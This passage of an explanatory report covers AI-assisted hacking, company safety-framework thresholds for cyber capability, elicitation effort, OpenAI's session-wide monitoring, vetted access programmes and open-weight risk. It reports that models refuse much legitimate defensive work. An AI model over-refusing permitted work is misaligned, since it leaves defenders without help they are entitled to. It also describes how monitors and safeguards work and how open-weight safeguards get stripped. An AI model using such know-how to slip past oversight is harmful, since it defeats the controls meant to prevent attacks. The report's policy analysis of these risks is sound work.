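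A harness does little to solve these problems, so they probably limit how many novices become successful criminals. They matter less to spies or political activists, who may want only the information. A company whose data is gone is also harmed whether or not the attacker solves them. An attacker who already belongs to a criminal network can rely on the network to handle them. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who used AI to speed up data theft and already had channels for selling what they stole. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

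### Defenders' access and the flaws that attackers use

Defenders can use the same models and install Claude Code as easily as attackers can. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to software until it fails. Security experts once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers became an important part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models in the long run, after a transition that could be difficult. Developers can use the models to find and fix flaws in their code before they release it, which leaves attackers fewer flaws to exploit.

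During the transition, attackers can move faster than defenders who have the same access to AI, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to fix many flaws and install the fixes on every machine. Epoch AI concludes that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, organisations would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. The organisations with the weakest security are also unlikely to be the first to use AI well. For many of them, the most useful measures are older ones that don't require AI. Against attacks like the FortiGate campaign, AWS recommends installing patches promptly, using better passwords and adding multi-factor authentication.

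A final objection is that records show attackers using few of the known flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly recorded exploited flaws equalled only 1.4% of the number of flaws published. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI help, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. If AI had made every flaw easy to exploit, we might expect much higher figures.

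The low percentage is partly due to rapid growth in the total. Compared with the previous six months, the number of published flaws rose by 45% and the number newly recorded as exploited rose by 10%, so the share fell even though attackers were using more flaws. Attackers also seem to have become faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But about 200 flaws came into use within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

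These data are a poor measure of misuse by novices in particular. They count flaws rather than victims, and one flaw can let an attacker into thousands of machines. The FortiGate campaign would add nothing to the count because it relied on weak passwords. The data also include only the AI-found flaws that somebody disclosed, which gives defenders a chance to fix them, and a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it.

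Garrity calls the impact so far "real but modest" and cautions that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw becomes public. That assessment is fair for the first half of 2026, but it is weaker evidence of what will happen as models that need little scaffolding reach more people, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had not yet appeared then.

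## How safety frameworks and access rules treat elicitation

The largest AI companies publish *safety frameworks*, policies that describe which capabilities a company considers dangerous and what precautions it will take if a model has them. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which new precautions begin. A model's measured ability depends on the test setup, so a threshold is hard to apply unless the company also decides how much help the model may have during testing.

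### Human guidance as part of the threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of the industry group's members as of January 2026. Most are variations on uplift or autonomy thresholds. A model meets an uplift threshold if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and an AI system meets an autonomy threshold if it can complete an attack without human intervention.

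| Company and level | What the model must be able to do | Who the attacker is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets | Anyone who can state a goal |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not specified |
| Anthropic, January 2026 wording | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not specified |
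| Amazon | Help find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Someone with roughly undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help exploit major flaws, or make novel attacks on hardened targets possible | A low-skilled person for the former, a well-resourced expert for the latter |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Take over a well-protected company network automatically | Not specified |

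OpenAI's Critical level depends most explicitly on the absence of human guidance. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, "given only a high level desired goal".

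The condition about a high-level goal nearly describes a single-instruction run. Neither condition rules out a harness, and the zero-day condition refers to a "tool-augmented model". The Critical level therefore excludes human help but allows software of any complexity. A model that meets a condition only in a scaffold that took months to build could count as Critical, just like one that meets it in Codex, although far more people could misuse the second model.

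### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. This was sensible because finding the best setup can take weeks, and the model might be dangerous in the meantime.

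By 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It relied on benchmarks, Irregular's tests and its own expert-led tests, in which the experts were not allowed to contribute ideas. It also built a new test with 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software it uses internally. All but one of the flaws in these targets were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

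OpenAI does not specify which of the two conditions Astra met. It summarizes Astra as able to exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which is close to the zero-day condition but slightly weaker than that condition's "without human intervention". The expert-led tests are good evidence that Astra needs no expert guidance. There is less public evidence that it can exploit "many" hardened systems, because OpenAI describes only two complete successes and Irregular saw none against fully hardened targets.

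The rating was still the cautious choice, and later evidence supports it. AISI concluded in December that the Zero Energy results were consistent with a Critical rating, although the test conditions favoured the models.

OpenAI released Astra to the public with stronger safeguards even though the model had reached the Critical level. In practice, the threshold determined which precautions the company took rather than whether to release the model.

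### Thresholds at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's threshold is based on consequences rather than autonomy. To apply it, an evaluator has to estimate who would use the model and how much damage they would do. A model that gives slight help to thousands of novices might cross the threshold even if it can't complete an attack alone. An autonomy test would miss that kind of harm, but its result is much easier to check. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how small uplift for many attackers differs from large uplift for one.

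Anthropic has changed its approach since January. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for hacking. Cyber offence is instead covered by Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts capabilities into tiers and was published to comply with a California law. The company still tests its models' hacking ability and restricts access to it.

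### Matching the attacker's effort

Testers who put little effort into elicitation may miss what an attacker could do, but with enormous effort they may measure capabilities that no likely attacker could achieve. One solution is to match the effort of plausible attackers.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed numbers in its policy with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". The earlier numbers included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold safety margin below each threshold. Anthropic dropped them because specific methods could become outdated and nobody could yet justify a precise margin. The main text of the policy's July 2026 version does not repeat the general requirement.

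Evaluators can omit even basic elicitation steps. When Anthropic introduced the rule, it disclosed that some of its evaluations had not asked the model to write out its reasoning or taken the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

The rule also appears in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories must give regulators a safety framework. The code asks them to match the elicitation abilities of the attackers relevant to each risk, and the tools and scaffolding that ordinary users will probably have.

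*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, including whether elicitation matches the efforts of threat actors. At least one framework scored 75% on that criterion, so a fairly detailed commitment is feasible. Overall scores were much lower, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework combining every company's best practices would have scored 54%.

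These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and the benchmark draws partly on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has tested enough. They may also help companies legally, because Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a violation is harder to prove if the framework promises little.

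### A novice and a state

A test that reflects what a novice could do would use Claude Code or Codex and a plain instruction, as RAND's retest largely did. Nobody with hacking expertise would choose the approach or correct the results. Experts helped even in OpenAI's browser test, where they noticed that Astra's first target lacked some defences. A novice might have stopped there, believing the attack had worked.

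The budget should still be generous, because someone with no technical skill may have several hundred dollars to spend. The tester should also try scaffolds that the novice could download. When someone publishes a better scaffold, every novice with access to the model can potentially do more. Stelling and colleagues therefore warn that improved scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same.

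A state can have engineers build a scaffold for one target, practise on a copy of the target's software and redirect the agent whenever it gets stuck. No evaluator can match that effort for every model and every target. Evaluators can more realistically have experts work with the model on a few important targets and then allow for what a larger team could add, though they will partly have to guess how much to allow.

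OpenAI's expert-led tests deliberately excluded expert help, so they measured what Astra could do on its own. Astra succeeded, but even if it had failed, it might still have been very useful to a team of experts. A model can therefore fall short of an autonomy threshold and still give a state considerable uplift.

The Frontier Model Forum finds that highly skilled, well-resourced attackers generally get little attention in safety frameworks. These attackers may gain less from AI at first but may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. OpenAI considered both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations when it designed Astra's safeguards.

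Companies can make these assumptions visible by writing them down before the test. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. For example, a company that had specified a novice with $500 and a week could not later present a failed test as evidence about state attackers. The method lets outsiders challenge the company's choice of attacker, though it can't ensure that the choice is right.

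### When withholding a scaffold helps

If a model is dangerous only in a scaffold that few people can build, keeping the scaffold private reduces misuse. For example, Sonnet 4 rarely reached anything valuable on the simulated company networks without Incalmo, so an unskilled attacker with only the model would have achieved little. This protection lasts only until someone else builds similar software, and attackers can also use a model to improve its own scaffold cheaply.

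Withholding a scaffold would do little to limit a model like Astra, which succeeded in a standard harness. Protection has to come from the model's behaviour, control over who uses it and the security of its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model).

OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and uses automated monitors that check conversations and can block a response. It can also apply stricter limits to accounts that seem risky, and suspend them in serious cases.

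Monitoring has to cover whole sessions because the individual steps of an attack, such as scanning a network, reading a settings file or testing a login, can look like an administrator's ordinary work. OpenAI therefore assesses risk across an entire operation, including steps that a user spreads over several sessions or accounts. This matters even more for single-instruction runs, where one sentence from the user can lead to thousands of actions by the agent, and those actions are much better evidence of the user's purpose than the sentence is.

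OpenAI restricts large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of chained exploits for users it has not vetted. The rule limits orchestration as well as individual answers, which makes sense if running many agents turns occasional discoveries into regular ones.

None of these measures would affect someone who stole the weights and ran the model privately, so OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved copies and tightened access to them before the release.

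### Vetted access and the cost to defenders

Vetted-access programmes try to separate security professionals from criminals by checking who the user is.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* describes the two tiers of OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, as they stood shortly before Astra's release. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer cyber restrictions, while Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for confirming exploits and advanced vulnerability research. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 2% for the Blue version of Sol and 1.5% for ordinary Sol.

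Those figures make Blue look almost useless, but results on more common defensive tasks are very different. OpenAI reports how often Astra completed them:

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building a proof-of-concept exploit, which confirms that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming, or attacking a system with permission to test it | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, Astra also completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities, but only 3.5% of the advanced requests. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. Individual members must also turn on extra account security, which is reasonable because attackers often steal credentials.

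Anthropic releases one model under two names. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, passed certain higher-risk requests to a less capable model, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic kept the split for version 5.2 in November.

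Under this arrangement, a public score may reveal little about the underlying model. A test of Fable measures what an ordinary user can get, while a test of Mythos comes closer to measuring what the underlying model can do. Evaluators need both results because the difference indicates how much the safeguards limit what users can get.

Defenders complain that models refuse too much of their work, and the companies' own figures support the complaint. With standard access, Astra almost never built the proof of concept that a defender needs to tell a real flaw from a false alarm. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. The company now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which removes one of the most obvious obstacles.

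Vetting solves the problem only for people who pass it. A large security company can easily document its work, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them. If such people wait months for access, flaws go unfixed for longer. That delay is worth accepting for the most dangerous abilities, but it is a strong reason to make vetting quick and keep the restrictions narrow.

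### Open weights

Access rules do not bind people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. As Zhang points out, the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its use or recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. The developer has to judge the risk before release, including the risk from scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

Kimi K2.5 shows how difficult that is. The Chinese company Moonshot released the model in January 2026, and AgentFlow later used it to find ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. A test of the model in a plain harness at release might not have predicted this. Testers of open-weight models should therefore use the best available scaffold and leave a margin for better ones.

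Developers can also try to remove the ability, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. Some of it would probably remain. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill largely to general progress in coding and reasoning. A developer can't remove those abilities without making the model much less useful.

Filtering may also be less effective under stronger elicitation. A scaffold can supply specialist knowledge that a model lacks, as Incalmo did, and users of open weights can train the model further. Filtering probably protects most against people who use the model as released, and least against a state whose engineers can do either.

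Restricting closed models to vetted users still gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before open-weight models can exploit them. Zhang cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that also holds for hacking, models with Astra's abilities could be available for anyone to download between March and September 2027.
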